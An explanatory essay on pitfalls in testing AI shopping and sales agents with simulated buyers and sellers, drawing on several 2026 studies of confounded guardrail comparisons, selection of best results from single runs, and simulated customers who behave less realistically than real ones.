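Even when a test has correct labels and enough trials, researchers can still attribute its results to the wrong cause. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, found this in their own simulation of hotel sales, where the same language model played both buyer and seller. They tested whether two rules for sellers would make deals better for the two sides combined. One rule stopped the seller from, among other things, asking about the buyer's budget, and the other stopped it from forcing optional extras into the basic offer.

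Much of the rules' apparent benefit came from the offer format. Sellers under the rules used a different format, which let buyers choose extras one by one. With that difference in place, the rules appeared to help all three sizes of model, with gains of 87.4, 35.0 and 28.8 on the researchers' scale. When the researchers gave everyone the same format and the same way of choosing, the results were a gain of 7.2, a loss of 13.9 and a gain of 23.8.

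A budget test could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a developer compares an old agent that reads web pages with a new one that has a stricter default and also receives itemized bills. If the new agent overspends less, that may be because of the bills, not the default. Both agents should receive the same bills, so that only the default differs.

Zhu and Chang also reran the four cases in which the rules had helped most with the largest model. The average gain fell from 229 to 37.6, with an interval from a loss of 34.2 to a gain of 109.3. Selecting the best results from a single run had greatly exaggerated the rules' effect. A developer who tests a new default in 36 cases will also find a few where chance makes it seem to work very well, and should rerun those before reporting them.

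The simulated sellers didn't behave as their instructions implied, either. One told to press harder for profit earned 33.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for the standard seller. This check covered only three buyer profiles, so it doesn't show that such instructions usually lower earnings. The researchers conclude only that their simulation can't yet show whether the rules work.

#### Simulated buyers

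Instructions may be just as unreliable for simulated buyers. A model told to play someone with only $400 in the bank may not act like that person.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in each conversation, a language model wrote the customer's next message from the same history the real customer had seen. Another model rated each message from 0 to 4 by how close it was to a purchase.

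The simulated messages were only 0.09 points too close to a purchase for customers who eventually paid, but 0.40 points too close for those who didn't. Real customers who didn't pay showed resistance in 25.1 percent of messages, compared with 13.5 percent for the simulated ones. The simulated customers rarely agreed to buy when the real ones hadn't, but they kept asking about things like the price when a real person would have lost interest. Telling the model it could be impatient or uninterested didn't solve this, because it also made the simulated paying customers less interested than the real ones.

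If simulated shoppers have the same weakness, they will answer a third question about tax when a real buyer would have closed the app, so the test would understate how much needless questions put buyers off. But the evidence comes from sales conversations at one company, and people may have more patience with an agent that works for them.

Simulated buyers may also read the small print more often than real ones do. In the simulated car rental market in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026), renters played by a language model read the terms on 82.5 percent of days. The paper compares this with field data in which 0.1 to 1 percent of shoppers opened a license agreement. A model that reads everything is more likely than a person to know about a resort fee before it sets a budget, so its answers are a poor substitute for a survey of people.

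A developer can check a simulated buyer against real ones before relying on it. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares what AI copies of particular people know about hidden fees with what those people know. Developers could do the same for budgets.

*Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) recommends comparing single replies as well as whole conversations, because the simulated assistant can make a conversation seem unrealistic. For a budget test, the developer could collect real conversations in which an agent asked whether a limit included tax, remove each buyer's reply, and have the simulated buyer write one. If 70 percent of the real buyers but 95 percent of the simulated ones said the limit included tax, a test using the simulated buyers would count too many purchases as overspending.
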